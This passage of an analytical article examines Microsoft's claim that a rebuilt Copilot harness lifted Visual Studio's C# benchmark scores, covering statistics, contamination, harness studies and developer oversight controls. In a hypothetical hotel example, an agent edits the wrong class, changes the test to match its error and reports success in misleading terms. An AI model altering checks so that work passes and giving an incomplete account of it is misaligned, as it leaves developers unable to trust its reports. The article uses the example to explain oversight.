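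Suppose the new harness really solves 14 more tasks with each of five models, and luck typically moves each measured gain up or down by about 6 tasks, as the middle row of the table implies. The largest of the five measured gains would then average about 21 tasks, or 13 percentage points. "Up to 21 more tasks" would be true, but developers could expect a gain of 9 percentage points.

Picking from among the models tested also makes it harder to rule out chance. A common correction multiplies the probability of getting such a result by chance by the number of models tested. With the least favourable overlap, testing two models would raise that probability from 3 to 6 percent, above the usual 5 percent limit. With the more realistic overlap, it would be about 1 percent even if 20 models were tested.

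The new version won with every model, which is some evidence that it is better. If the versions were equally good, five wins out of five would happen by luck only once in 32 times. But in the results section of her post, Abo Sheasha doesn't state how many models Microsoft tested. Her phrase "across capability levels and providers" implies at least two, and two wins out of two would happen by luck one time in four. A lead of a single task would also count as a win. Figures for the other models would remove much of this uncertainty, but the section has none. A developer who uses a Claude model, for example, knows only that the gain was between 1 and 21 tasks, if Microsoft tested that model at all.

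She doesn't give the number of runs either. GitHub did when it published its own tests of the shared harness. On one benchmark of 89 tasks, it ran each combination of agent and model at least five times and showed how much the results varied. On benchmarks with fewer than 100 tasks, it reported the best of five runs, which inflates scores. Microsoft's test had 157 tasks, above that cut-off, so if the .NET team followed the same convention, it probably ran each task once.

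GitHub also reported that every agent in its main comparison had the same context window, medium thinking effort and a two-hour limit, with web tools off. Abo Sheasha names the model but no other settings. If the new chat let GPT-5.6 Sol think longer than the old one did, some of the gain came from the extra thinking. Users would still benefit, but they could have had that part of the gain earlier by changing a setting.

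### How the tasks reached the test

Microsoft used 157 "of its tasks", so the full benchmark must be larger. Some tasks may be unsuitable for harmless reasons, such as depending on an old version of Windows or having tests that fail at random. A team could also drop tasks after seeing the results, which would make the comparison worthless. Nothing suggests that Microsoft did this, but Abo Sheasha doesn't explain why it used only 157.

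A more likely problem is that the team used the same tasks to improve the new harness. The company must have had some measurements by July, when Abo Sheasha gave her talk on the rebuilt agent. Between July and November, developers may have tried changes on the benchmark and kept those that raised the score. This is a sensible way to build software, and GitHub describes its own benchmarks as a way to improve the harness continuously. But a harness adjusted to certain tasks will do somewhat better on them than on new ones. The usual remedy is to keep some tasks away from the developers until the end.

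To create SWE-Sharp-Bench, Mhatre and colleagues started with the 100 most popular C# projects on GitHub and kept the active ones that they could build and that had at least 5,000 stars, which users give to show approval. They looked at each project's 1,000 most recent pull requests and kept those that referred to an issue, changed the test files and had been merged into the project. They then ran the tests on the old code, and all had to pass. At least one had to fail when they added the new tests, and all had to pass again when they also added the fix. Finally, two of the researchers read every remaining task and removed those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests.

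Each of these filters makes the tasks easier to score but less like ordinary work. Such a benchmark excludes poorly described bugs in projects without tests, although these are common in company software. Microsoft's benchmark also needs working tests, so it must share some of this bias.

### Fixes the model may already know

If the "real C# projects" are public, GPT-5.6 Sol's training data may have included the correct fixes, which could inflate its score. This problem, known as contamination, was one of two reasons OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

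OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash returned the description of a username validation bug and the new line of code that fixed it.

The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one case, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, but that name did not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

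Those faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible to solve fairly, no model could score above 84 percent without prior knowledge of the tasks or lucky guesses. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 96.2 percent with a simple harness, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a better model may have solved some of them without such knowledge, but a score that high makes it hard to rule out memorization.

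The same model reached 79.0 percent on Microsoft's tasks with the new Copilot and 65.6 percent with the old one. These lower scores suggest that the tasks are harder, less familiar to the model, or both. Faulty tests may also account for some of the new Copilot's 33 failures.

Contamination would distort Microsoft's comparison less than it would a comparison of different models. Both versions of Copilot used GPT-5.6 Sol, so both could draw on any fixes the model had memorized. Both would tend to solve those tasks, which would raise both scores and hide part of the difference between the harnesses. Leaked fixes could still favour the new version if it could search the web during the test and the old one could not, because it might have looked some of them up. GitHub switched off web tools in its own tests, but Abo Sheasha doesn't mention whether the .NET team did.

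Abo Sheasha doesn't name the benchmark or link to its tasks in her results. This may keep the tasks out of future training data, at least if the projects are private too, but outsiders can't check the tests or repeat the comparison.

### Comparison with SWE-Sharp-Bench

Microsoft could also have run both versions of Copilot on SWE-Sharp-Bench, a public set of 150 tasks from its own researchers. Mhatre and colleagues released the tasks, the software that collected them and the records of the agents' work, so outsiders could have checked the result.

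The best score that Mhatre and colleagues recorded was 47.3 percent, for GPT-5 with a harness called OpenHands. Each agent had one attempt at each task and up to two hours to finish. AI probably became much better at C# within a year, but this score and Copilot's 79.0 percent come from different tasks, models and harnesses, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed to the difference. Within SWE-Sharp-Bench, the same GPT-5 agent solved 62.5 percent of the tasks from one image-processing library and 41.5 percent of those from Avalonia, so a different mix of projects would have changed the total.

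The public benchmark does show that results in Python are a bad guide to C#. Claude Sonnet 4 with the SWE-agent harness solved 66.6 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are in Python, but only 44.7 percent of the public benchmark's C# tasks. The human fixes in C# changed 4.9 files and 131 lines on average, compared with 1.2 files and 14 lines in Python, and the descriptions were often very short. Python remained easier after Mhatre and colleagues adjusted for the size of the fixes. A test on C# was therefore the right choice for Visual Studio's users, even though it meant giving up the better-known benchmark.

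As a rough comparison, SWE-Sharp-Bench ran nine models in two harnesses, and no model's two scores differed by more than about 4 points. Which harness did better depended on the model. Microsoft's 13.4-point gap is much larger, perhaps because the old Copilot harness had more room for improvement.

SWE-Sharp-Bench draws on popular open-source projects such as Polly, which helps programs recover from failed connections, and Serilog, which keeps logs. Microsoft's set adds Azure, Aspire and WinForms, which are closer to what many companies build with Visual Studio. If its tasks are sound, Microsoft's set may represent developers at those companies better than SWE-Sharp-Bench does.

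### Work that the test leaves out

A benchmark built from issues can include feature requests as well as bugs. In SWE-Sharp-Bench, between 61 and 65 percent of the tasks are bug fixes, depending on which of the paper's two counts is right, and most of the others are requests for new features. The mix in Microsoft's set is unknown, but each task must end in a code change that tests can check. This excludes work that produces no patch, such as telling a developer where a program empties the shopping basket (Abo Sheasha's own example), advising on how to structure a new program, or reviewing a colleague's work.

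Benchmark tasks are also described more clearly than most requests. *RealSWE* (2026) reports that 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 candidates for SWE-bench Verified and removed those with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests, which left 500. The benchmark in *RealSWE* replaces the original issue texts with requests like those users really make. If the .NET team screened its tasks similarly, its results apply best to developers who describe their problems well.

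Tests of this type also leave out the developer. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) describes a standard set-up in which an agent receives a problem, works alone and submits a patch. *SWE-Touch* (2026) notes that in SWE-bench Verified, no user sends messages or makes edits while the agent is working. Microsoft probably ran its 157 tasks this way too, since including a developer would require a person or a program simulating one. If so, the score excludes any benefit from redirecting Copilot in the middle of a task, which is one of the main features of the new chat. It would also miss any harm from an agent that proceeds when it should ask a question.

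Abo Sheasha says Microsoft has also tried the new harness on several other programming languages, including C++ and Python. She gives no scores and doesn't mention the old version, so Microsoft may not have compared the two. The lack of scores matters less for Python, since most Python developers use other editors, but Visual Studio's C++ users have no figure for how much the new harness improves their results.

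## Whether a better harness improves the same model's work

Abo Sheasha draws a general rule from Microsoft's results: "Give the same model a better harness, and you get better results." If "better" means higher-scoring, the rule is true by definition. A testable version of the rule is that changing the harness, with the model, tasks, reasoning effort and budget fixed, changes the resolution rate by more than run-to-run variance, which is how much a score moves when the same system repeats the same tasks.

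This version still doesn't identify which harness will win. To call one better, a tester has to pick it before seeing the results, for example by finding the winner on one set of tasks and checking that it also wins on another.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits the variation in scores into four parts, which amounts to this:

score = overall average + model + harness + interaction + chance

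"Interaction" means how well a particular model and harness fit together, for instance whether the editing tool suits the model.

### The Copilot Studio evaluation

Microsoft has also compared the new shared Copilot harness with the "Standard" harness in Copilot Studio, its product for building custom agents. In internal evaluations published on 28 October 2026, the shared harness raised the pass rate on the same tasks by 10.8 percentage points with an OpenAI model and by 22.1 points with an Anthropic model.

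The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tasks. If about half the attempts passed, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 7 points with 100 tasks per harness, so the 10.8-point gain could be luck. With 400 tasks, the typical shift would be 3.5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for that gain. The 22.1-point gain would be hard to attribute to chance in either case.

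The harnesses differed most after a tool call failed. Agents on the Copilot harness kept trying to solve the problem in 84 to 91 percent of cases, and agents on the Standard harness did so in less than 7 percent. The Copilot agents were also more than seven times as likely to retry the failed tool successfully later in the conversation.

The Standard harness was a weak baseline for persistence. Lubenheimer's *Copilot Studio Has Three Harnesses Now* (2026) quotes Microsoft's documentation, which describes the Standard harness as following the topics and rules that the agent's author has defined. The agent can therefore continue after a failed customer lookup only if the author has planned for it. The new harness retries and looks for other routes by itself, so much of the gap in persistence comes from the difference in design.

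Visual Studio's old agent mode was a stronger starting point, since it could already find and fix errors in its own work in 2025. We therefore can't use the Copilot Studio figures to predict how much Visual Studio will improve, but they do show that a model can do much better once the software lets it recover from a failure.

Microsoft adds that changing models had little impact on pass rates. However, the two gains it reports differ by 11.3 points. If Microsoft compared the same two models on both harnesses, the gap between them shifted by 11.3 points when the harness changed, so they were more than 5 points apart on at least one harness. If they were level on the Standard harness, they would be 11.3 points apart on the new one.

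The new harness also made nearly twice as many model calls. More calls give the agent more chances to notice and repair mistakes, so some of the gain may come from the extra work. Better caching still cut the net cost of processing input by 15 to 21 percent, though that figure excludes the cost of the text the model writes.

### GitHub's comparison with Claude Code and Codex CLI

In mid-2026 GitHub tested the shared harness against two much stronger competitors, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. It compared Copilot CLI with Claude Code using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and with Codex CLI using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GitHub ran five benchmarks for each of the four models, for a total of 20 comparisons.

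| Benchmark | What it tests | Models with which Copilot CLI resolved fewer tasks than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 bug fixes in Python projects | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder engineering work with larger code changes | Sonnet 4.6, by a little |
| SkillsBench | Use of skills, which are instructions an agent can load for a task | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 89 tasks on the command line | GPT-5.4 |
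| Win-Hill | Internal tasks in Windows containers | None |

Copilot CLI did worse in six of the 20 comparisons and equally well or better in the other 14. GitHub calls this "effective parity" because the differences in either direction were within run-to-run variance. Copilot CLI also used fewer tokens in 18 of the comparisons. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, where it used 7 and 4 percent more, respectively.

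GitHub controlled the conditions more tightly than most such tests do. It gave the agents the same context window, thinking effort and prompt limits, and ran them all without MCP servers or tool search.

GitHub's choice to report the best of five runs on small benchmarks is harder to defend. The best of five is typically about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Suppose two harnesses both average 60 percent, but one has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and the other has 4. Their best runs would be about 62 and 65 percent, so the less consistent harness would look better.

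In GitHub's separate analysis of TerminalBench 2.0, which covers every run and uses each agent's default settings, Copilot completed at least as many tasks as any competitor using the same model. But in the main comparison, it trailed Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark. When two harnesses are this close, their order can depend on the settings and on whether the tester reports every run or only the best.

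Overlapping runs don't prove that two harnesses are equally good, either. If single runs typically vary by 3 points, the average of five runs varies by only about 1.3. Two harnesses whose averages differ by 4 points could then have overlapping runs even though one is better. Small differences may therefore not show up in GitHub's results, but a gap like the 13.4 points in Visual Studio would have been easy to see.

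The two companies' findings are consistent if improving a harness helps a lot until it reaches a certain standard, and only a little after that. Copilot Studio moved from a scripted design to an autonomous one, while GitHub compared products that already did the same job well. Visual Studio's result may mainly show how far its old chat had fallen behind.

Microsoft could check this by running Claude Code and Codex CLI on the same 157 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. If both solved about as many as the new chat, the old chat would be the outlier. If both solved about 103, as the old chat did, the new harness would have some real advantage in C#.

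### Independent tests with the model held fixed

To test whether a better harness improves a model's work, researchers give the same model the same tasks in several harnesses, which some call "scaffolds". Companies that sell harnesses have an interest in the results, so independent comparisons are especially useful.

*Does your harness matter more than your model?*, by the Belgian research institute imec, compared Claude Code, Codex and a small harness called Pi on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code solved 33 tasks, Codex 31 and Pi 28. With GLM-5.3-Flash, they solved 32, 33 and 32 respectively. imec had expected the harness to matter more, and concluded that developers could pick whichever popular harness they liked.

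Sixty-four tasks are too few to rule out a modest difference. If two harnesses get different results on a dozen tasks, luck typically produces a gap of three or four tasks, and only a gap of about seven, or 11 percentage points, stands out clearly. Pi's results are also slightly flattering, because imec corrected them for failures in which one or two of its agents repeatedly got stuck printing the same sentences until imec's system stopped them after four hours.

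*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two harnesses that differ more in design, running ten models in each on 300 tasks from the same benchmark. Mini-SWE-agent gives a model little more than a command line, while OpenCode is a full product with many tools. For the Qwen family, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest model to 2.67 with the strongest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model of the other family, scored 34.3 percent with OpenCode and 33.7 percent with mini-SWE-agent.

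A lead of 2.67 points is eight tasks out of 300. If the two harnesses disagreed on a fifth of the tasks, chance alone would typically produce a gap of that size. A strong model with a command line can apparently fix bugs about as well as one with a full set of tools.

The Visual Studio result seems odd by comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol is a strong model and Microsoft's tasks came from real issues, so one might expect even a move from a bare harness to a full one to add only a few points. Perhaps C# projects, with their larger fixes and Windows-only parts, need more help from the harness than the Python, JavaScript and Go projects in SWE-bench Pro. Or the old harness may have hindered the model, for example through misleading tool descriptions or lost test output. Running the same model on Microsoft's tasks with the minimal mini-SWE-agent harness would help to decide, since a better score than the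 old chat's would suggest the second explanation.

On larger jobs, a full harness helped strong models more. Hu and colleagues also used ProgramBench, whose 200 tasks each require an agent to rebuild an entire program from scratch. OpenCode scored 8.80 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.34 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Weaker models did not benefit in the same way, probably because they couldn't make good use of the extra tools.

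*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or checking policy cases. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 66.5 and 73.1 out of 100, depending on the harness. Without Nanobot, the weakest harness, its range narrowed to 69.8 to 73.1. These scores include partial credit. The share of tasks it completed in full varied more, by 9.1 points, and that measure will matter more to a developer who needs a finished repair.

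Yao and colleagues also ran a fairer test, choosing the best harness on some tasks and checking it on others. Picking the best harness for each model, instead of one for all, raised the share of new tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. The average score hardly changed. So some of the advantage of matching the harness to the model carries over to new tasks, but that part is much smaller than the gaps in a table of winners and losers suggest.

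*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences for two other strong models. On 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness but only 19 in Pi. GPT-6 Astra solved more in Pi, 38 compared with 31 in OpenHands. Pi has just four tools, for reading, writing and editing files and running commands, yet GPT-6 Astra also did better with it than with OpenAI's own Codex.

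Li and colleagues counted each task once and did not measure run-to-run variance. By the coin-toss calculation used for Microsoft's test, Claude's drop of 17 tasks would occur by chance only about 3 times in 100, even assuming the least favourable overlap between the tasks solved with each harness. GPT-6 Astra's gain of seven tasks could well be due to chance.

Records of the agents' work show that a small design choice in a harness can determine whether a model passes a task. Kimi K3, another model in the study, had to move some text in an image. In both Pi and a harness called openJiuwen, it started an image editor with a command that never finished. Pi set no time limit on commands, so the agent waited until its 40 minutes ran out. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then worked out that it had forgotten to close the editor, found that the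 finished image already existed, and passed.

An agent in Visual Studio can have the same problem when a test waits for a password or a window waits for a click. If the harness stops the command and reports the timeout, the model can try to fix the problem. The model may look incapable if the harness waits forever, because it never gets the chance to try.

Leaderboards provide more results, but they are weaker evidence because the teams that submit to them may use different settings. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, GPT-5 scored 33.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6 percent with Codex CLI.

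| Source | Model | Tasks | Lowest and highest score across harnesses | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 300 | 33.7 and 34.3 | 0.6 |
| imec | GLM-5.3-Flash | 64 | 50.0 and 51.6 | 1.6 |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 274 | 66.5 and 73.1 | 6.6 |
| imec | Qwen3.8-27B | 64 | 43.8 and 51.6 | 7.8 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 49.2 and 60.3 | 11.1 |
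| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 30.2 and 57.1 | 27.0 |

Each gap at the bottom of the table comes from comparing five harnesses on only 63 tasks. Comparing more harnesses or using fewer tasks widens the gap between best and worst by chance, even when the harnesses are equally good. But 27 points is too large a gap to explain by chance. The restated rule holds for some pairs of harnesses and fails for others, including the two in SWE-Sharp-Bench's C# tests.

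### More work or better work

A harness can raise a score by making the agent work longer, for example by running the tests five times instead of twice or reading 40 files instead of ten. The user still gets a better result, but the agent uses more tokens and takes longer. Abo Sheasha gives no token or step counts with the results for the 157 tasks, so we can't tell whether this happened. The new chat's shorter answers don't show that the agent did less work, because most of an agent's work happens before it answers.

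The best evidence on this comes from Hu and colleagues, who added five components to mini-SWE-agent, first one at a time and then all together. They tested each version on ProgramBench with a limit of 300 steps.

| Addition to mini-SWE-agent | Change in score, Qwen3.7-Max | Change in prompt tokens | Change in score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Change in prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +8% | +3.54 | +19% |
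| Subagents made for the task | +5.91 | +7% | +4.46 | −10% |
| Compression of earlier work | −4.86 | −54% | −3.85 | −77% |
| All five components | +7.37 | +16% | +6.21 | +7% |

Subagents designed for ProgramBench, such as one that compares the new program's behaviour with the original's, improved DeepSeek's score and cut its prompt tokens by 10 percent. General subagents, with roles such as architecture design and test generation, made its score worse and increased its prompt tokens by 52 percent.

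The experiment doesn't entirely rule out that some of the improvement came from the agents working longer within the same limit. With all five components, they took 28 and 43 percent more steps, made far more tool calls and wrote more text, although the number of prompt tokens rose only a little.

A count of steps can mislead, as two of the rebuilt programs show. While rebuilding jq, a data-processing tool, mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times to study its behaviour and then passed 25 percent of the tests. The fuller harness wasted less effort, running the original 43 times and passing 68 percent. With the calendar program calcurse, mini-SWE-agent started too soon, checking the original only three times and passing 62 percent, while the fuller harness checked it 45 times and passed 75 percent.

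Comparisons of whole products also suggest that spending more isn't enough to improve results. Yao and colleagues report that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost 2.97 times as much as a harness called OpenClaw and fully completed a smaller share of tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, where it solved five fewer tasks. In imec's test, running all 64 tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash cost about $23 in Codex and $45 in Claude Code, with nearly identical results.

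But a wasteful harness losing to an efficient one doesn't show that neither would gain from a larger budget. To tell whether the new harness or the extra work explains the gain in Visual Studio, Microsoft would need to test both versions of the chat at two budgets. If the old chat used an average of 1 million tokens per task and the new one 2 million, Microsoft would limit the new chat to 1 million and give the old chat enough extra work to reach 2 million, running each test several times. The harness would explain the gain if the new chat still solved about 124 tasks on the smaller budget, and the extra work would explain it if the old chat reached 124 on the larger one.

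Raising a limit does not help an agent that stops before reaching it. A test could instead give the old chat two attempts at every task and count the task as solved if either attempt passes. This favours the old chat, since a developer would have to know which attempt to keep. If the old chat still solved fewer than 124 tasks, a doubled budget could not explain the upgrade's improvement. If it solved more than 124, the result would be inconclusive, because repeated attempts can greatly raise such a count, as they did for the early SWE-agent.

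*MedicalHarness* includes the rule for when to stop in its definition of a harness, so the decision to continue is also part of the harness. An agent that runs the tests once more before answering is using a better stopping rule as well as more tokens. The controlled comparison shows scientists which change caused the gain, but a developer may only want to know whether the extra fixes are worth the extra credits and minutes. To answer that, Microsoft would need to publish the credits and time each version uses per resolved task.

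### The model's share

Changing the model in a fixed harness can raise scores more than any harness swap among good products. The page *Claude Code* on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists four models in that harness on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 percent at about a quarter of the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.5, of September 2025, scored 15.6 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4, of four months earlier, a slightly larger gain than Visual Studio got from its new harness.

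On the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the effects of harness and model are closer in size. Hu and colleagues found a gap of 19.4 points between the best and worst harnesses with one model, and 22.8 points between the best and worst Claude models in one harness. Both gaps depend on what people happened to submit, so adding one very old model or one badly made harness would make that factor look more important.

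Much of the disagreement about whether the model or the harness matters more comes from which models and harnesses were compared. Microsoft saw little effect from changing models in Copilot Studio, where the harnesses had very different designs and the models were presumably all recent and capable. Li and colleagues summarize an analysis of ALE-Claw, which found that results varied more across models than across harnesses, and that a lean harness kept its accuracy at a lower cost.

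*Harness-Bench* found that the harness's effect depended on which harnesses and models were compared. The five leading harnesses averaged between 65.3 and 66.3 across all the tasks, so choosing among them made almost no difference overall. The eight strongest models differed more, averaging from about 66 to 71 on the general tasks across seven harnesses, so the model mattered more for a user who already had a good harness. But Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in another harness, Goose, a gap more than three times as large as any between two of the eight strongest models in the same harness. Models with higher average scores generally varied less from one harness to another.

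Sometimes the choice of model can't be separated from the choice of harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.9 points in OpenHands but lost to it by 30.2 points in Pi. The harness made by a model's own developer isn't always the best one for it. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, but Codex was never the best for GPT.

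A Visual Studio user who picked a model under the old harness has a reason to compare models again after the upgrade. The new harness did better with every model Microsoft tested, but the gains could easily have been unequal, so the model that came second before November may now come first.

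## How a developer can follow and correct Copilot during a task

The software around a model can keep the agent from making an error, help the agent find and repair it, or help the developer catch it early. In the car park example, the agent repaired its own mistake after a test failed. Most of the new chat's controls are meant to help the developer catch errors early.

Following and correcting Copilot during a task is most useful for errors that tests rarely catch. Microsoft's *Plan Before You Build* (2026) describes a developer who discovers, after a dozen file changes, that Copilot has taken a completely different approach from the one they had in mind: "The code isn't wrong… it just isn't what you were going for."

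### Correcting the agent midway

Windows Central reports that developers can type instructions in the new chat while Copilot is working on a task. Microsoft's *Get started with GitHub Copilot agent mode* covers the older agent, and the only way it gives to interrupt a request is to cancel it, which stops every running tool and command. In October 2025, Visual Studio Magazine (2025) reported that Microsoft advised developers who wanted to change a plan midway to stop the response, edit the plan and restart, because edits made during a response might not take effect immediately.

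VS Code had steering months earlier. A copy of its Copilot changelog on CoCalc lists, for January 2026, three experimental options for a message sent during a task: queue it, steer the agent with it, or stop the agent and send it as a new request.

The model receives new text only when the harness sends the next prompt, so a correction sent during a task presumably waits until the current round ends. If Copilot has just started a five-minute test run, cancelling may be quicker.

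Suppose a hotel's booking program has two reminder classes (named units of C# code). `ArrivalReminder` emails guests before their stay, and `PaymentReminder` emails them before a bill is due. The developer wants guests to have more time to pay and writes, "Send the reminder three days ahead instead of one," but Copilot picks `ArrivalReminder` instead of `PaymentReminder`.

| Round | What Copilot does | Files changed so far |
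|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the project for "reminder" | 0 |
| 2 | Reads `ArrivalReminder` and its test | 0 |
| 3 | Changes 1 day to 3 in `ArrivalReminder` | 1 |
| 4 | Changes the test to expect 3 days | 2 |
| 5 | Rewrites the email that begins "Your stay starts tomorrow" | 3 |
| 6 | Runs the tests, which pass | 3 |
| 7 | Answers that the reminder now goes out three days ahead | 3 |

A developer who notices the wrong class name after round 3 can write, "Wrong class. Undo that edit and change `PaymentReminder`." Copilot then needs one round to reverse the edit and about six to do the right job, for a total of ten including the first three. If the developer notices only at the end, the total is 13 rounds, seven for the wrong job and six for the right one.

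Developers can easily undo Copilot's finished work. In the older agent mode, a "Restore" button returns the code to a checkpoint saved before the request. This mode has no step-by-step undo, but developers can keep or undo individual pieces of code. Since May, they have also been able to see all of Copilot's edits in one tab and accept or undo them by file or by piece, according to GitHub.

Correcting Copilot midway therefore saves three rounds, or one minute if a round takes 20 seconds, but only if the developer is watching. Watching ten tasks of this length takes more than 20 minutes, so if Copilot picks the wrong class in one of them, the developer would lose time by following every step. Glancing at the first edit of each task is a better use of time.

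Early correction matters much more if the developer would otherwise miss the error. The tests don't reveal it, because Copilot changed the test to match its mistake, and neither does the final answer, which repeats the developer's own wording. The hotel might find out weeks later, when guests are still paying late. Early correction also matters more when Copilot does something that a checkpoint can't reverse. Restoring the code would not recall an email that Copilot had sent to real guests while trying out its change.

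Steering can cause new errors. If the developer writes only "I meant `PaymentReminder`", Copilot may change that class and leave the first edit in place. The abandoned attempt also stays in the conversation, where it takes up room and could mislead the model later. After a long failed attempt, it may be safer to restore the checkpoint and start a new conversation with a clearer request.

### Results, subagents and separate conversations

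Developers have to notice a mistake before they can correct it. According to Windows Central, the new chat shows the results of Copilot's actions instead of just listing the steps it attempted. A developer who sees only "Ran the tests" can't tell whether the tests failed or whether the command found any tests to run. In the hotel example, a result that showed the changed line would also show which class it was in.

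Work by subagents is harder to follow. In VS Code, a subagent receives only a prompt written by the main agent, not the rest of the conversation, and doesn't pause for feedback (Microsoft, 2025). In May, Microsoft's public documentation for Visual Studio still did not list subagents as an available feature (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026).

This arrangement can hide a mistake from the main agent. Suppose the main agent asks a subagent to find "the code that sends the reminder". The subagent finds `ArrivalReminder`, stops searching and reports that class. The main agent has no sign that a second class exists. In the new chat, a card lists each of the subagent's steps as it happens, so the developer could see that it opened one file and never looked at the payment code. If subagents in Visual Studio don't pause for feedback either, the developer would have to correct the main agent or cancel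 the task.

Each conversation now has its own tab, as Downie announced in November. Tabs make it easier to keep unrelated work apart. If a developer asks about the hotel's reminders and then about its room photos in the same conversation, the model receives the reminder discussion again with every question about photos. Since May, a ring beside the prompt has shown how much of the context window a conversation has used. When the ring is nearly full, the harness may soon summarize earlier instructions, and the developer can repeat any that must be kept.

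Tabs could also tempt developers to run several tasks at once. They may then check each task only when it has finished, and lose the chance to correct it midway.

### What a short answer leaves out

Shorter answers leave developers more time to review the change itself, which is the reason Microsoft gave for them in July. A long answer can hide its one important sentence among descriptions of edits the developer can already see. However, the developer can see from the code that the reminder now goes out three days ahead, but not that Copilot found two kinds of reminder and guessed which one the developer meant.

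A reviewer needs to know about that guess more than about any of the edits. Other useful facts are also easy to leave out, such as a change to a test's expected result or a simpler repair that Copilot tried and abandoned. Leaving such facts out saves little time if the developer then has to work out the reason from the code or ask for it.

Since July, owners of a GitHub organization have been able to write instructions that shape Copilot's answers for all its members. An owner could ask Copilot to list in every answer any assumption it made and any test it changed, which would add only a line or two. Microsoft describes these instructions as a way to set preferences, not to enforce policy, and individual developers can turn them off.

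### Permissions that last for a session

In the older agent mode, Copilot asks for confirmation before it runs a terminal command or uses a tool that isn't built in. The developer can allow the tool once, for the current session, for the current solution (Visual Studio's term for a group of related projects), or permanently. In the November version, Copilot also saves each session's tool permissions and conversation mode, so a developer who returns to an earlier conversation presumably no longer has to grant the permissions again.

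Each permission request gives the developer a chance to check what Copilot is about to do. In the hotel example, a request to run a command called `send-test-email --all-guests` might be the developer's only chance to stop a test email from going to every guest. However, repeated requests are a nuisance, and people who see too many may approve them without reading.

The risk of giving a tool lasting permission depends on the tool. According to Microsoft's guide to the older agent, it can edit files only in the open solution or folder, but its terminal commands have no such limit and run with the same permissions as Visual Studio. The guide describes approval by tool, so allowing the terminal to run tests may also allow every later command in that session. A cautious developer could give lasting permission to tools that only read or search and keep approving terminal commands one at a time,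 so that the remaining approval requests are the ones worth reading.

### The specialised agents

Copilot Chat also offers specialised agents, each with instructions and tools for one kind of work. The most useful difference between them is what each agent compares the work with.

| Agent | What it checks against | An error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The developer's opinion of a written plan | The wrong class, before any edit |
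| Debugger | The program's behaviour while it runs | A repair for something that isn't the cause |
| Test | The results of tests | Code that gives a wrong result in a tested case |
| Profiler | Measurements of speed | An "optimization" that makes nothing faster |
| Git | The record of code changes | An edit that doesn't belong in the change |
| Modernize | A newer version of .NET, or Azure | Code that no longer works there |

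The agent menu in the July preview listed all six agents. The one-line description of Abo Sheasha's November announcement mentions "built-in agents" but doesn't name them. Version 18.12 probably includes the same six, since Microsoft was still adding features to the Git agent in September.

It is less certain that all six run on the new harness. In July, the rebuilt agent was a separate entry in the same menu. In September, Microsoft's *Visual Studio 2026 release notes* (2026) still distinguished it from the "previous Ask and Agent modes". If some of the specialised agents kept the old harness in November, the result on 157 tasks doesn't apply to them.

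The Plan agent gives the developer the earliest chance to catch an error. It explores the code with read-only tools, asks questions if the request is ambiguous, and writes a plan to a file. The developer can edit the file or discuss changes in the chat. Copilot doesn't change any code until the developer clicks "Implement plan". In the hotel example, the agent might ask which reminder the developer means. Even if it guessed wrong, the plan would probably name `ArrivalReminder`, and the developer could correct one line of text instead of three files.

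Planning may also help an agent that nobody is supervising. When Microsoft added an earlier form of planning to agent mode, it reported "around 15% higher success and 20% more tasks resolved" on SWE-bench with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Microsoft, 2025). That gain came from the agent using its own plan, so any benefit from a developer's corrections would be additional. The gain may also have shrunk as models improved. Under Microsoft's post about the Plan agent, one reader wrote that a similar mode in VS Code had brought the agent's interpretation closer to his intentions. Another replied that only the earliest models had needed it.

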